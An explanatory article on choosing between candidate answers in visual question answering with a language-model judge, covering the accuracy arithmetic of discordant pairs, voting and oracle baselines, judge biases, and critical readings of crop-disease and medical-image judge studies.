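# Using a language-model judge to choose between candidate answers in visual question answering

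## What judge selection is and when it can raise accuracy

Visual question answering is the task of answering a natural-language question about a given image or video. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its usual form, in which a system takes an image and a free-form question and returns an answer in natural language. Its example questions range from simple counting ("How many slices of pizza are there?") to questions that require some knowledge of the world, such as whether the person in a photograph has 20/20 vision. About 89% of the answers in its dataset were a single word.

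Most visual question answering systems today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and generate text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three components. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model processes the question and generates the answer, and a fusion mechanism lets the language model use the image vectors as it does so. The language model generates its answer piece by piece, usually by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Answers from two different models will differ even more often.

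Producing several candidate answers takes little compute, but the system has to return one of them. In judge selection, another model, called the judge, is used to choose. The judge is a language model or vision-language model instructed to score the candidates or pick one. Judge selection raises accuracy if the judge's picks are right more often than the answers the system would have returned without it.

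### From an image to a final answer

For example, a user might ask two models how many slices of pizza a photograph shows. Model A answers "Eight." Model B answers "Six; two of the original eight slices are missing." A program then sends the judge the photograph, the question and the two answers under neutral labels, and asks for the label of the better answer. The judge writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with "B", so the program shows the user only B's answer. Neither the program nor the judge had a known correct count to check against. The judge has removed an error if the photograph shows six slices, but it has replaced a right answer with a wrong one if B mistook a shadow for a gap.

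This arrangement is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers together and names the better one. In pointwise scoring, the judge instead sees one answer at a time and gives it a mark, say out of ten, and the answer with the higher mark is chosen. Both methods go back at least to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which studied language models as judges of chatbot replies and called the pointwise method "single answer grading". The paper describes drawbacks to both. In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so four answers make six pairs and eight make twenty-eight. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and the marks may shift when the judge model changes. If two answers both earn eight out of ten, the marks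 give the program no basis for choosing between them.

A judge can also take more than two answers at once, which the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls list-wise judgment. The survey treats the form of the input separately from the form of the output, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection.

The prompt can also include the image, unless the judge accepts only text, and often includes a list of criteria. A system for a particular field, such as diagnosing crop disease from photographs, can use criteria from that field. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language judge on a general-purpose list with a fixed order of importance: harmfulness, then accuracy, then detail. If both answers are harmless and a judge using this order cannot tell which is accurate, it will choose the more detailed one, which in the pizza example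 is B, whatever the photograph shows.

The third possible item is a reference answer, which is a known correct answer. A test set has one for every question, but in ordinary use there is none. The judge can instead answer the question itself first and then use that answer as a reference. Zheng and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to work out its own solution before grading, the failures fell to 6. When it solved the problem in a separate call and then saw its own solution as the reference, they fell to 3. The test was very small, but the failures included elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, and the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge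 Without Seeing* (2026) applies the same method to questions about images.

### Choosing an answer and grading one

Judges are also used for grading, which measures how good a model is when the correct answer is available. Results from grading and selection are easily misapplied to each other. In *VIALS* (2026), a typical grading benchmark with questions about scientific images, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and one candidate, and decides whether the two answers mean the same, which is largely a matter of comparing texts. Agrawal and colleagues graded answers without a judge by collecting answers from ten people for each question and giving full credit to any answer that at least three of them had given. Choosing an answer for use is harder because the judge must work out which candidate is right from the image and its own knowledge, without a reference answer.

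Pi and colleagues used both choosing and grading in one experiment. They sampled four responses to each question in MM-Vet, a test with free-form answers, and had their judge pick one without seeing a reference answer. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, then graded the picks against reference answers. Selection raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 64.0 to 67.8. This gain reflects how well the judge chose, while the grader's reliability affects only how accurately the gain is measured.

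Agreement with human preferences is a third, separate quantity. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The raters chose which chatbot reply they liked better, and the figure excludes ties. A judge that matches people's preferences this often can still be much worse at telling which of two confident statements about a photograph is true.

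### The arithmetic of a choice between two answers

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong and the judge must return one of two candidates, A or B. Let a be the probability that only A is right, c the probability that only B is right, and b the probability that both are right. In the remaining cases, both are wrong.

When both answers are right, the system is right whichever one the judge picks. When both are wrong, no pick can help. The choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of the two is correct, and such a pair is a discordant pair. Discordant pairs make up a share a + c of all questions. If the judge picks the right member of a discordant pair with probability q, then

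accuracy with the judge = b + q(a + c).

Model A alone is right with probability a + b. The judge improves on it when b + q(a + c) is greater than a + b, and subtracting b and dividing by a + c gives the condition

q > a/(a + c).

If B is the better model, the same reasoning with the letters swapped gives a threshold of c/(a + c), so the threshold always comes from the better model.

Suppose A is right on 60% of questions, B on 50%, and both on 40%. Out of 100 questions, 40 have two right answers, 20 have only A right, 10 have only B right, and 30 have none. The judge must choose correctly on more than 20 of the 30 discordant pairs, a q above two thirds, to be more accurate than always choosing A.

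| How the system chooses | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Always B | 50 |
| Coin toss | 55 |
| Judge with q = 0.6 | 58 |
| Always A | 60 |
| Judge with q = 2/3 | 60 |
| Judge with q = 0.8 | 64 |
| Oracle selection | 70 |

The judge with q = 0.6 picks the right answer more often than not, and it beats both a coin toss and model B. But its accuracy is two points lower than that of always using A, which gets 20 of the 30 discordant pairs right. A judge can therefore do worse than always using the better model even if it beats chance on such pairs or improves on the average of the two models. A coin toss always yields exactly that average, here 55%.

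Another way to calculate the change in accuracy is to treat A's answer as the default and count what happens when the judge replaces it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call a replacement a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one and a regression if it does the reverse. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions. If the judge with q = 0.6 is equally reliable whichever model is right, it makes 6 rescues among the 10 questions where only B is right and 8 regressions among the 20 where only A is right. The net loss is two questions in a hundred, as before. Separate counts are more informative than the net figure, which is the same for a method with 10 rescues and 8 regressions as for one with 2 rescues and no regressions.

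The bar depends on how much the two models' errors overlap as well as on their accuracies. If A is still right on 60% of questions and B on 50%, but both are right on only 30%, then half of all questions give discordant pairs. The bar drops to 0.6, and a perfect chooser would reach 80%. If both are right on 48%, B is the only one right on just 2% of questions, so the bar rises to about 0.86 and even a perfect chooser would gain only two points over A. In general, the bar is 1/2 + g/(2d), where g is the accuracy gap between the models and d is the share of questions that give discordant pairs. A second model is therefore most useful when it is nearly as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes.

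A measured q is an average over a particular set of discordant pairs, so the same judge can have a high q for one pair of models and a low one for another. It also rests on fewer cases than the size of the test suggests. With 100 questions and 30 discordant pairs, a judge whose true q is 0.6 will have a measured q between about 0.43 and 0.77 in most repetitions of the test, a range that includes the two-thirds threshold.

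### Two samples from one model

A less accurate judge can still help when both candidates come from the same model under the same settings. Neither candidate is better on average, so a equals c, and a/(a + c) is one half. Any judge that picks the correct answer in more than half of the discordant pairs will then raise accuracy.

The size of the gain follows from the same formula. Let p be the probability that one sample is right on a given question, and let the two samples be independent. Both are right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p). Substituting these gives

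accuracy with the judge = p + (2q − 1)(p − p²).

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this expression to model one round of a knockout tournament, in which the judge picks a winner from each pair of candidates and the winners are paired again. The gain from a round is largest when p is 0.5 and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, because the two samples are then nearly always both right or both wrong. At p = 0.5, a judge with q = 0.6 adds five percentage points in one round. With eight samples and three rounds, the same judge would raise accuracy from 50% to about 65%, and with enough rounds accuracy would approach 100%.

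That last result depends on the strong assumption that, for every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the question, the judge is more likely to pick the right one. Chen and colleagues themselves call this requirement "somewhat restricted". If a particular wrong answer reliably fools the judge, further rounds will tend to promote it.

### Votes, best-of-N and the oracle

A judge should be compared with simpler selection rules. The one that takes the least computation is the majority vote, also known as self-consistency, which samples several answers and returns the most common one. The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but not more than half.

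A vote cannot decide between two differing answers, because each has one vote. The program can break the tie at random or fall back on a default model. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) notes that, in its own voting baseline, random tie-breaking between two valid answers gives no systematic advantage over a single draw. A vote needs at least a third sample and answers that a program can recognise as the same. That is easy for answers like "six" and "eight" but much harder for two paragraphs describing a lesion on a leaf.

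Even with many samples, a vote can only find an answer that the model already favours. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that produces the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, so that drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) describes a question that mentions a seed growing into a tree, although the answer that fits the image is "leaf". Of eight samples from one vision-language model, five were "seed" and three were "leaf", so the vote returned "seed". The model had the image as input for each sample, but the vote only counts the answers. In principle, a judge could check the image again and correct the error, which is the main reason to expect a judge to improve on a vote.

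In best-of-N selection, the system samples N answers. A scoring function or a multimodal model acting as judge then rates them, and the system selects the highest-rated answer (Wan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*). Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but also that the set includes a wrong answer that the judge rates highly. Chen and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall as N grows if the verifier is imperfect.

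The upper limit for all these rules is oracle selection, which hypothetically picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. *GenSelect* (2025) reports it as Pass@N. For two answers, q = 1 and the accuracy is a + b + c, or 70% in the worked example. Computing it requires the reference answers, so *ReSolve* (2026) treats it as a control for evaluation rather than a deployable system. *ReSolve* also points out that the limit applies only to selection, because a model that reads the candidates and then writes its own answer can be right when all of them are wrong.

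A judge can improve on a vote by at most the difference between the vote's accuracy and the oracle's. Ma and Zhang measured this difference on 150 text-only competition mathematics questions, taking 16 samples from each of three open models. The vote was right 78.4% of the time and the correct answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time, so a perfect judge could add about nine percentage points. In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, no sample had the correct answer.

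With many candidates, the equivalent of a discordant pair is a question with at least one right and one wrong sample. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) scores its verifier only on such questions, so that questions where every sample is right or every sample is wrong don't dilute the result. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 32 samples per question, the verifier selected a wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the verifier did worse than the vote where most of the samples were already correct, choosing correctly 92.7% of the time compared with 99.7%. A selector that is excellent at recovering correct minority answers can still lose some of that gain on questions where the majority was already right.

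A combination of two models should also be compared with the better model alone, because an improvement over the weaker one is not enough to justify combining them. Ma and Zhang found that a stronger second model could often correct the first model's vote. Yet pairing their weakest model with either of the stronger ones gave lower accuracy than a plain vote over eight samples from the stronger model, which also cost less. This is the condition q > a/(a + c) in another setting.

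### Three known biases

Zheng and colleagues described three biases that can make a judge's choice depend on something other than quality. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt, most often first place in their tests. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Self-preference, which they called self-enhancement bias, is a tendency to overrate text from the judge's own model, though their data were too limited to show whether this effect was real. Their judges read only text, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds all three biases in judges that also see images.

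The formula shows how each bias would affect accuracy in its extreme form. A judge that always takes the first answer, with the order set at random, has a q of one half, so it does no better than choosing at random. For a judge that always takes the longer answer, q is the share of discordant pairs in which the longer answer is correct, which may be high for one pair of models and below one half for another. If the judge runs on model A and always prefers A's writing, the system in the worked example always returns A's answer and scores 60%, the same as model A alone.

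## Choosing between two answers about crop disease

Caption-Prompt-Judge is a method for answering questions about photographs of diseased crops. A vision-language model writes two answers to each question, and a language model picks one using criteria from plant pathology. *CPJ* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a short conference paper, introduced the method, and *Agri-CPJ* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added the prompts, the scoring rubrics and a second test. The method prompts existing models without training them. In the main result, it raised the share of photographs in which a small model named the right disease from 11.0% to 33.7%, and the judge accounts for about two of those 22.7 percentage points.

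### From the photograph to two answers

First, a large vision-language model, either Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, writes a caption of about 100 words for the photograph, describing the plant's form and colour and the appearance, extent and severity of any symptoms. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model not to name the crop or the disease, so a caption may mention orange-brown pustules on long, slender leaves, but not wheat or rust. They imposed this rule because a name in the caption could determine the answering model's diagnosis before it had analysed the symptoms.

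In *CPJ*, the model that wrote the caption then scores it out of ten for accuracy, completeness, detail, relevance and clarity. If the score is below 8, it rewrites the caption using feedback on its faults, and the cycle can repeat up to a set limit. About 35% of first drafts hinted at a diagnosis, such as by calling a lesion typical of late blight, and removing the hints took 1.8 rounds on average. Raising the threshold to 8.5 improved the captions slightly but roughly doubled the number of rounds.

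Next, a smaller model receives the photograph, the caption, the question and a few worked examples, and writes two answers. Zhang and colleagues tested two models in this role, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-VL-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. For a diagnosis question, one answer focuses on the disease and the other on the crop, although the prompt tells the model to name both the crop and the disease in each answer. For an advice question, one answer covers treatment and prevention, and the other explains the disease and its causes.

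Finally, GPT-5 reads the caption, the question and the two answers, and picks one. Zhang and colleagues withheld the photograph so that GPT-5's interpretation of it would not override the caption. This gives up the judge's main advantage over a majority vote. GPT-5 can assess whether an answer fits the caption and makes sense as plant pathology, but if the caption describes rust pustules as brown spots, it cannot detect the error. The whole process takes three to five model calls per question.

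### How the judge scores a pair

GPT-5 scores each answer on five criteria, with a different set for each kind of question.

| Diagnosis questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|
| Plant accuracy: the right crop species | Accuracy: scientifically correct information |
| Disease accuracy: the right disease or pest | Completeness: all relevant aspects covered |
| Symptom accuracy: a precise description | Specificity: exact rates, timings and methods |
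| Format: both plant and disease named | Practicality: advice a farmer can act on |
| Completeness: a full, professional answer | Scientific validity: evidence and proper terms |

Each criterion earns between 0 and 1, and the score is the average:

Score(A) = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅)/5.

The answer with the higher score wins. GPT-5 gives each answer its own score, as in pointwise judging, but sees both answers while scoring, as in pairwise comparison. The prompt specifies a total out of five instead of an average, which puts the answers in the same order. If the totals are within 0.3 of each other, the tie-breaking rule in the prompt favors the answer with more marks for plant and disease accuracy.

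An invented pair of answers shows how the marks combine. The photograph is of a potato leaf with early blight, and the caption mentions dark spots with concentric rings. Answer 1 reads "Potato with early blight. There are brown spots on the leaves." Answer 2 gives the wrong diagnosis, late blight, but describes the rings, the yellow margins and how much of the leaf is affected.

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
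|---|---|---|
| Plant accuracy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Disease accuracy | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Symptom accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Format | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Completeness | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The totals are equal, so the tie-breaking rule applies and Answer 1 wins. But the rubric allows half a mark for the right type of disease. If GPT-5 gives Answer 2 that half mark because both diseases are blights, Answer 2 scores 4.5 and wins by more than the tie-breaking margin. A farmer would then get the wrong diagnosis because it came with a better description. Zhang and colleagues write in the extension that their weights prioritize correct identification over polished prose, but the formula and the printed rubric give all five criteria equal weight.

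### The judge's share of the gain

The main test used CDDMBench, a benchmark for crop disease diagnosis. A model must name the crop and the disease in each of 3,000 test images, and a response counts as correct if it contains the right name. The benchmark also has 20 knowledge questions about ten diseases. GPT-4 marks each of these answers from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance and accuracy, and the benchmark scales the result to 100.

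Without captions, GPT-5-Nano named the right disease in 11.0% of the images. Captions from GPT-5-mini raised this to 31.6%. Adding worked examples and the judge raised it to 33.7%, or 63 more of the 3,000 images. Rewriting the draft captions also improved disease accuracy only slightly. With captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the drafts added 19.2 points and rewriting them added another 1.2.

The judge's contribution depends on the baseline used for comparison. The table below shows how scores after the judge stage differ from scores with captions alone and with captions plus worked examples. Crop and disease changes are in percentage points, and advice changes are in points out of 100.

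| Answering model | Caption writer | Baseline | Crop | Disease | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | GPT-5-mini | Captions | +3.08 | +2.10 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5-Nano | GPT-5-mini | Captions and examples | +4.48 | +3.90 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5-Nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Captions | +2.00 | +1.40 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5-Nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Captions and examples | +3.10 | +1.80 | +1.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-5-mini | Captions | +22.61 | +7.63 | +5.5 |
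| Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-5-mini | Captions and examples | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Captions | +25.60 | +13.29 | +4.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Captions and examples | +1.51 | +0.90 | +1.0 |

The judge stage also uses the worked examples, so comparing it with the rows with examples comes closest to isolating the judge's effect. For Qwen-VL-Chat, nearly all the improvement came from the examples, and the judge added less than one point on disease. For GPT-5-Nano, this comparison overstates the judge's benefit. The examples lowered that model's advice score from 84 to 76 with GPT-5-mini captions, and most of the judge's 8.5-point gain makes up for that loss. Captions alone are a fairer baseline for GPT-5-Nano because anyone building such a system around it could leave the examples out.

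The advice scores are also very coarse. With 20 questions, a gain of 0.5 in the total equals one extra mark from GPT-4 on a single answer.

*CPJ* reports two sets of scores for the judge stage that do not fully agree. For GPT-5-Nano with Qwen captions, the main table gives 53.20% for crops, 32.80% for diseases and 76 for advice. The ablation study, which adds the components one at a time, gives 52.40%, 32.50% and 73.0. By the ablation's figures, the judge made the advice worse, since the score was 75.5 with captions alone and 74.5 with examples. *CPJ* also labels the final stage of the ablation "Five-shot + LLM-as-a-Judge" but reports the largest few-shot gain for Qwen-VL-Chat at three examples, so part of the change at that stage may come from a different number of examples.

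Neither paper tests GPT-5 as the answering model. The system already uses GPT-5, which can read images, but only to judge answers from the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Ranario and Earles (2025), in *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, tested both models on open-ended questions from 17 plant disease datasets. GPT-5 named the right condition 24.9% of the time and GPT-5-Nano 15.5%. Their photographs and prompts differ from those in CDDMBench, but the nine-point gap is more than twice the largest gain in disease accuracy that the judge added over captions and examples. Having GPT-5 answer the questions itself might have been simpler and more accurate.

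### Whether the judge had the correct answer

The full scoring formula compares each candidate with a reference answer on every criterion. Both papers also describe the judge this way in their text, and *Agri-CPJ* lists the reference answer among GPT-5's inputs. CDDMBench supplies the correct labels, but a farmer does not have them, and a system that had them would not need a judge to choose between answers.

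A judge that grades two diagnoses against the correct one and keeps the better one is close to oracle selection. It would still sometimes choose worse than a perfect chooser. As the potato example shows, a wrong diagnosis can win on the other criteria, and the judge has to pick one answer for both the crop and the disease.

The results table in *CPJ* raises the same doubt. According to its caption, the scores "represent the highest of two candidates". The table shows the judge's performance if Zhang and colleagues kept whichever answer GPT-5 scored higher, but it shows oracle selection if they graded both answers against the labels and kept the better result. The extension prints the same results without that sentence.

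The judge's prompt, printed in the extension's appendix, suggests that GPT-5 worked without a reference. GPT-5 is instructed to compare Answer 1 and Answer 2 on the five criteria, with no mention of a correct answer. The prompt's worked example contains a question, a caption and two answers, but the caption includes the names of both the apple leaf and the disease, Alternaria blotch, which the captioning rules forbid. If the captions in the test had also included such names, GPT-5 would have had a form of reference.

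GPT-5's scores are further evidence that it did not check answers against the labels. The answers it selected averaged 4.9 out of 5, but in the best configuration, 66% of the final answers failed the keyword test for the disease and 37% failed it for the crop. An answer loses one mark for a wrong disease and one for a wrong crop, but only half a mark if the disease type or crop genus is right. Even if every error had lost only half a mark, the average could not have exceeded about 4.5. Unless keyword grading missed many correct answers or the average comes from a different set of questions, GPT-5 was scoring how plausible an answer looked given the caption.

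The two accounts can't both be right, and checking the text that the judging script sends to GPT-5 would show which one is. If the text includes the reference answer, the reported gains are probably higher than a farmer would see. They would also imply that the two answers seldom differed in correctness, which limits how much any judge could gain by choosing between them. A perfect judge beats a random pick by half the share of pairs in which only one answer is correct. If a random pick would score the same as the model did with examples, GPT-5-Nano's gain of 3.9 points on disease would mean that only about 8% of pairs were of this kind. For Qwen-VL-Chat with the same captions, the figure would be 0.6%.

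### Two answers that rarely compete

Such a low share is plausible because of how the system produces its candidates. The prompt asks for both answers in one reply, from the same photograph and caption. A model that has just written "leaf rust" in its first answer will usually repeat it in the second. Zhang and colleagues describe the two answers as complementary, so a judge that has to discard one is often choosing which topic to keep.

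*Agri-CPJ* includes an example with a tomato leaf. The disease-focused answer identifies the fungus *Alternaria solani* and proposes a rotation of fungicides. The crop-focused answer describes the tomato plant correctly but does not address the pathogen, although the instructions required both answers to name the disease. GPT-5 gave the disease-focused answer 4.8 and the crop-focused answer 4.2, and chose the first. The choice is sensible, but it takes little knowledge of plant disease to see which answer addresses the problem. The 4.2 is also too high. Under the diagnosis rubric, an answer that names no disease should lose one mark for disease accuracy and half a mark for format, which leaves 3.5 at most.

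Advice questions have the same feature. If a farmer asks how to control wheat leaf rust, the answer about treatment is the obvious choice over the one about the fungus's life cycle, and a fixed rule could choose it without a model. Neither paper reports the accuracy of either the disease-focused or the crop-focused answers alone, so the threshold a/(a + c) from the first section is unknown, and the judge may have done worse than always taking the disease-focused answer.

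The original paper doesn't compare the judge with a random choice between the two answers, and neither paper tests always taking the longer one. The extension gives figures for random choice, but they conflict. In one passage, the judge's picks beat arbitrary ones by about 2 percentage points. In another, 73% of the selected answers on disease classification were correct, compared with 51% of answers drawn at random from the same pairs. Even with a perfect judge, a 22-point advantage requires at least 44% of the pairs to be discordant, meaning that one answer is right and the other wrong. The 73% is also more than double the best disease accuracy in the main table, so it must come from an easier subset or a different way of grading. The 2-point figure fits the table much better. It would mean that the judge picked correctly in 70% of discordant pairs if 10% of all pairs were discordant, but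 in only 55% of them if 40% were.

The strongest evidence for the judge is its agreement with experts. Two plant pathologists with doctorates scored 396 pairs of answers using the same five-point rubric, and their choices matched GPT-5's in 94.2% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.88. These figures imply chance agreement of about 52%, so the choices were probably split fairly evenly between the two answer positions, and GPT-5 was not always choosing Answer 1.

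The agreement is still weak evidence of accuracy. The experts applied the rubric to all kinds of pairs, not only discordant ones. When both answers name the right disease, or both name the wrong one, two careful readers can easily agree on which is more complete. Zhang and colleagues note that the two experts share an institutional background and that the pairs come from a single benchmark. Agreement on the discordant pairs alone would be a better measure of the judge's value.

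### Wordy answers and keyword grading

Zhang and colleagues also sorted a sample of 150 predictions by type of error. Early infections with few visible symptoms accounted for about 18%, plants with more than one disease for 12%, and poor captions, often from blurred images, for 8%. In about 5% (seven or eight predictions), the judge chose a wordy answer over a more accurate one, which is the verbosity bias described in the first section. That share is larger than the judge's whole gain on disease. If each of those cases replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, fixing them would add as much as five points.

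An earlier version of the rubric included response length as a criterion. Zhang and colleagues report in the extension that they removed it after seeing the judge prefer longer but less accurate answers, and that this cut such errors from about 12% to 5%. They are inconsistent about whether the 12% is a share of all selections or only of the wrong ones. Length can still earn marks indirectly, because a longer answer has more room for the details that the criteria reward. Both sets reward completeness, the diagnosis set rewards detailed symptoms, and the advice set rewards exact rates and timings.

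*CPJ* proposes length-normalised scoring as a remedy but gives no formula. Dividing the score by the number of words would penalise length too heavily. An answer with 4.0 marks in 20 words would beat one with 4.8 marks in 30, and the best strategy would be to write almost nothing. A milder correction could subtract the amount by which scores usually rise with length. It would be simpler to ask the answering model for two answers of equal length, which would remove most of the problem before the judge saw them.

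The test's grading may also favour long answers. A keyword grader checks for the correct name but ignores wrong ones, so the response "early blight, though late blight or leaf spot is possible" passes if any of the three diseases is the true label. A judge that rewards completeness will tend to choose answers that mention more, and some of those will pass without being better diagnoses. The format criterion has a similar effect, since an answer with no disease name cannot pass. Part of the judge's gain could therefore come from picking answers that suit the grader. Neither paper reports how long the answers are or how many diseases they name, so the size of this effect is unknown.

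Keyword grading can also understate a model's accuracy. Ranario and Earles give the example of a model that wrote *Puccinia sorghi*, the scientific name of the fungus that causes common rust in maize. A search for "common rust" would miss it. They regraded the open-ended answers with a language model that had the true label and decided whether each answer meant the same thing. Measured disease accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and by 14 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A human reviewer who checked cases where the two methods disagreed agreed with the language model in 88% and 87% of them. Changing the grading method can thus change measured disease accuracy several times as much as the judge did. If GPT-5 tended to choose answers with common names over those with scientific names, the keyword score would rise even if the diagnoses were no better.

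### A test with fixed options

Multiple-choice questions remove this problem because the grader checks only a letter. In the extension, Zhang and colleagues ran the same system on 767 four-option questions from *AgMMU* (Gauba, Pi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 116,231 conversations between members of the public and agricultural experts. The judge raised GPT-5-Nano's accuracy from 77.31% to 77.84%, or four more correct answers, and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 64.28% to 64.54%, or two more.

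Two entries in the table of results by category appear to be in the wrong columns. As printed, GPT-5-Nano's accuracy on plant management questions fell from 90.06% to 74.48% when the judge was added, while its accuracy on species recognition rose from 75.17% to 92.55%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge's rubric penalised practical advice in approximate language, but a swap is a simpler explanation. There were 161 management questions and 145 species questions. A score of 92.55% is possible with 161 questions (149 correct) but not with 145, and 74.48% is possible with 145 questions (108 correct) but not with 161. The reported overall accuracy is also correct only if the two entries are swapped.

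With the entries swapped, the judge gave GPT-5-Nano four more right answers on management, three more on diseases and two more on symptoms, but four fewer on insects and one fewer on species. It therefore corrected at least nine wrong answers and replaced at least five right answers with wrong ones. If there were no other such changes, choosing by coin toss on those 14 questions would do at least as well about one time in five.

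## Judging by expert criteria in medicine and other fields

Medicine is a broader test than crop disease of whether a judge can apply a field's criteria without a reference answer. For *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two candidate answers, and compared the choices of 32 models with those of doctors. The best model agreed with the doctors on 68.9% of pairs, and several did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

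### How the doctors compared answers

Ding and colleagues took their questions from five public datasets, which include radiology and tissue images, and balanced them across 13 organs and body regions. To remove easy questions, they tried each one on five small vision-language models and kept it only if fewer than three answered correctly. Medical professionals then rewrote or discarded questions that were ambiguous, irrelevant or too simple. Twelve larger models answered the remaining questions, and the researchers randomly picked two answers to each.

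Three general practitioners, each with four to five years of clinical experience, chose the better answer on six criteria. Accuracy means that the medical information is correct, and relevance means that the answer keeps to the question and the image. Comprehensiveness means covering matters such as risks and alternative diagnoses. Creativity means showing insight, such as noticing a subtle early sign, and responsiveness means giving a clear, structured reply. The sixth criterion is which answer is better overall. A majority vote settled uncertain cases.

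As evidence that the labels are reliable, Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases. This is weak evidence, because at least two of three people will always agree when choosing between two answers. They also report that all three doctors agreed on most of the criteria, which is stronger evidence.

The judge receives the image, the question, both answers and a short definition of each criterion. Neither its prompt nor the doctors' guideline puts accuracy ahead of the other criteria.

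### Medical models and trained judges

The table shows how often selected models agreed with the doctors on the better answer overall.

| Judge | Kind of model | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | General, OpenAI | 68.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | General, open | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General, open | 65.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General, Google | 63.5 |
| MedDr | Medical | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B after judge training | Judge-trained | 57.5 |
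| HuatuoGPT-Vision | Medical | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 54.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | General, open | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | General, OpenAI | 52.1 |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical | 51.3 |
| Molmo-7B | General, open | 51.2 |

GPT-4o's overall score is probably a misprint. Its scores on the 13 organs average 56.3%, and the organs have similar numbers of cases, so the overall score should be close to that.

The organ scores also suggest that the test had fewer than the stated 1,026 cases. For example, GPT-4o scored 55.36% on an organ with 80 listed cases. No whole number out of 80 gives that percentage, but 31 out of 56 does. Across all organs, the percentages are consistent with a total of about 760 cases. A judge guessing on that many cases would usually score between 46% and 54%, so the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, Med-Flamingo and Molmo-7B are consistent with guessing. Differences between organs are even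 less certain. Qwen2-VL-7B ranged from 40% to 67%, but with 50 cases per organ, guessing would often give anything from 36% to 64%.

Medical training did not produce good judges. The five medical models scored between 51.3% and 57.8%, below several general models of similar or smaller size. Training a model specifically to judge helped somewhat. Ding and colleagues raised Qwen2-VL-7B's agreement from 52.2% to 57.5% by training it on 10,000 further questions to reproduce responses from the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. Training it to prefer the large model's responses over those of a two-billion-parameter model raised agreement only to 54.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the next version of the same model, reached 65.0% without judge training.

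Like the plant pathologists' agreement with GPT-5, these percentages cover all kinds of pairs, and Ding and colleagues don't report how many were discordant. If 40% were, a judge that was right on 90% of the discordant pairs and guessed on the rest would agree with the doctors 66% of the time, and it would be very useful for choosing a diagnosis. A judge that guessed on the discordant pairs would be no better than a coin toss for that purpose, but it would also reach 66% agreement if it matched the doctors on 77% of the other pairs.

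One printed example shows how a judge can misapply the criteria. The question is what an image of the blood vessels in an eye mainly shows about the condition of the retina. Answer A reports abnormal blood vessels. Answer B says the image shows the retina's vessels, which supply oxygen and nutrients. GPT-4o preferred B on all six criteria, and one reason it gave was that B mentioned possible abnormalities, although B mentions none. GPT-4o seems to have applied one general preference to all six criteria instead of judging each separately.

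### When criteria conflict

A judge that follows criteria should be able to prefer one answer on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 425 pairs of answers to questions about images, 299 for open-ended questions and 126 for reasoning questions with a verifiable answer. Nine doctoral students in computer science compared the answers on one criterion at a time. The judges did the same and were told to ignore everything else. Most pairs in the benchmark were kept because the students preferred different answers on different criteria, so such conflicts are much more common there than in ordinary use.

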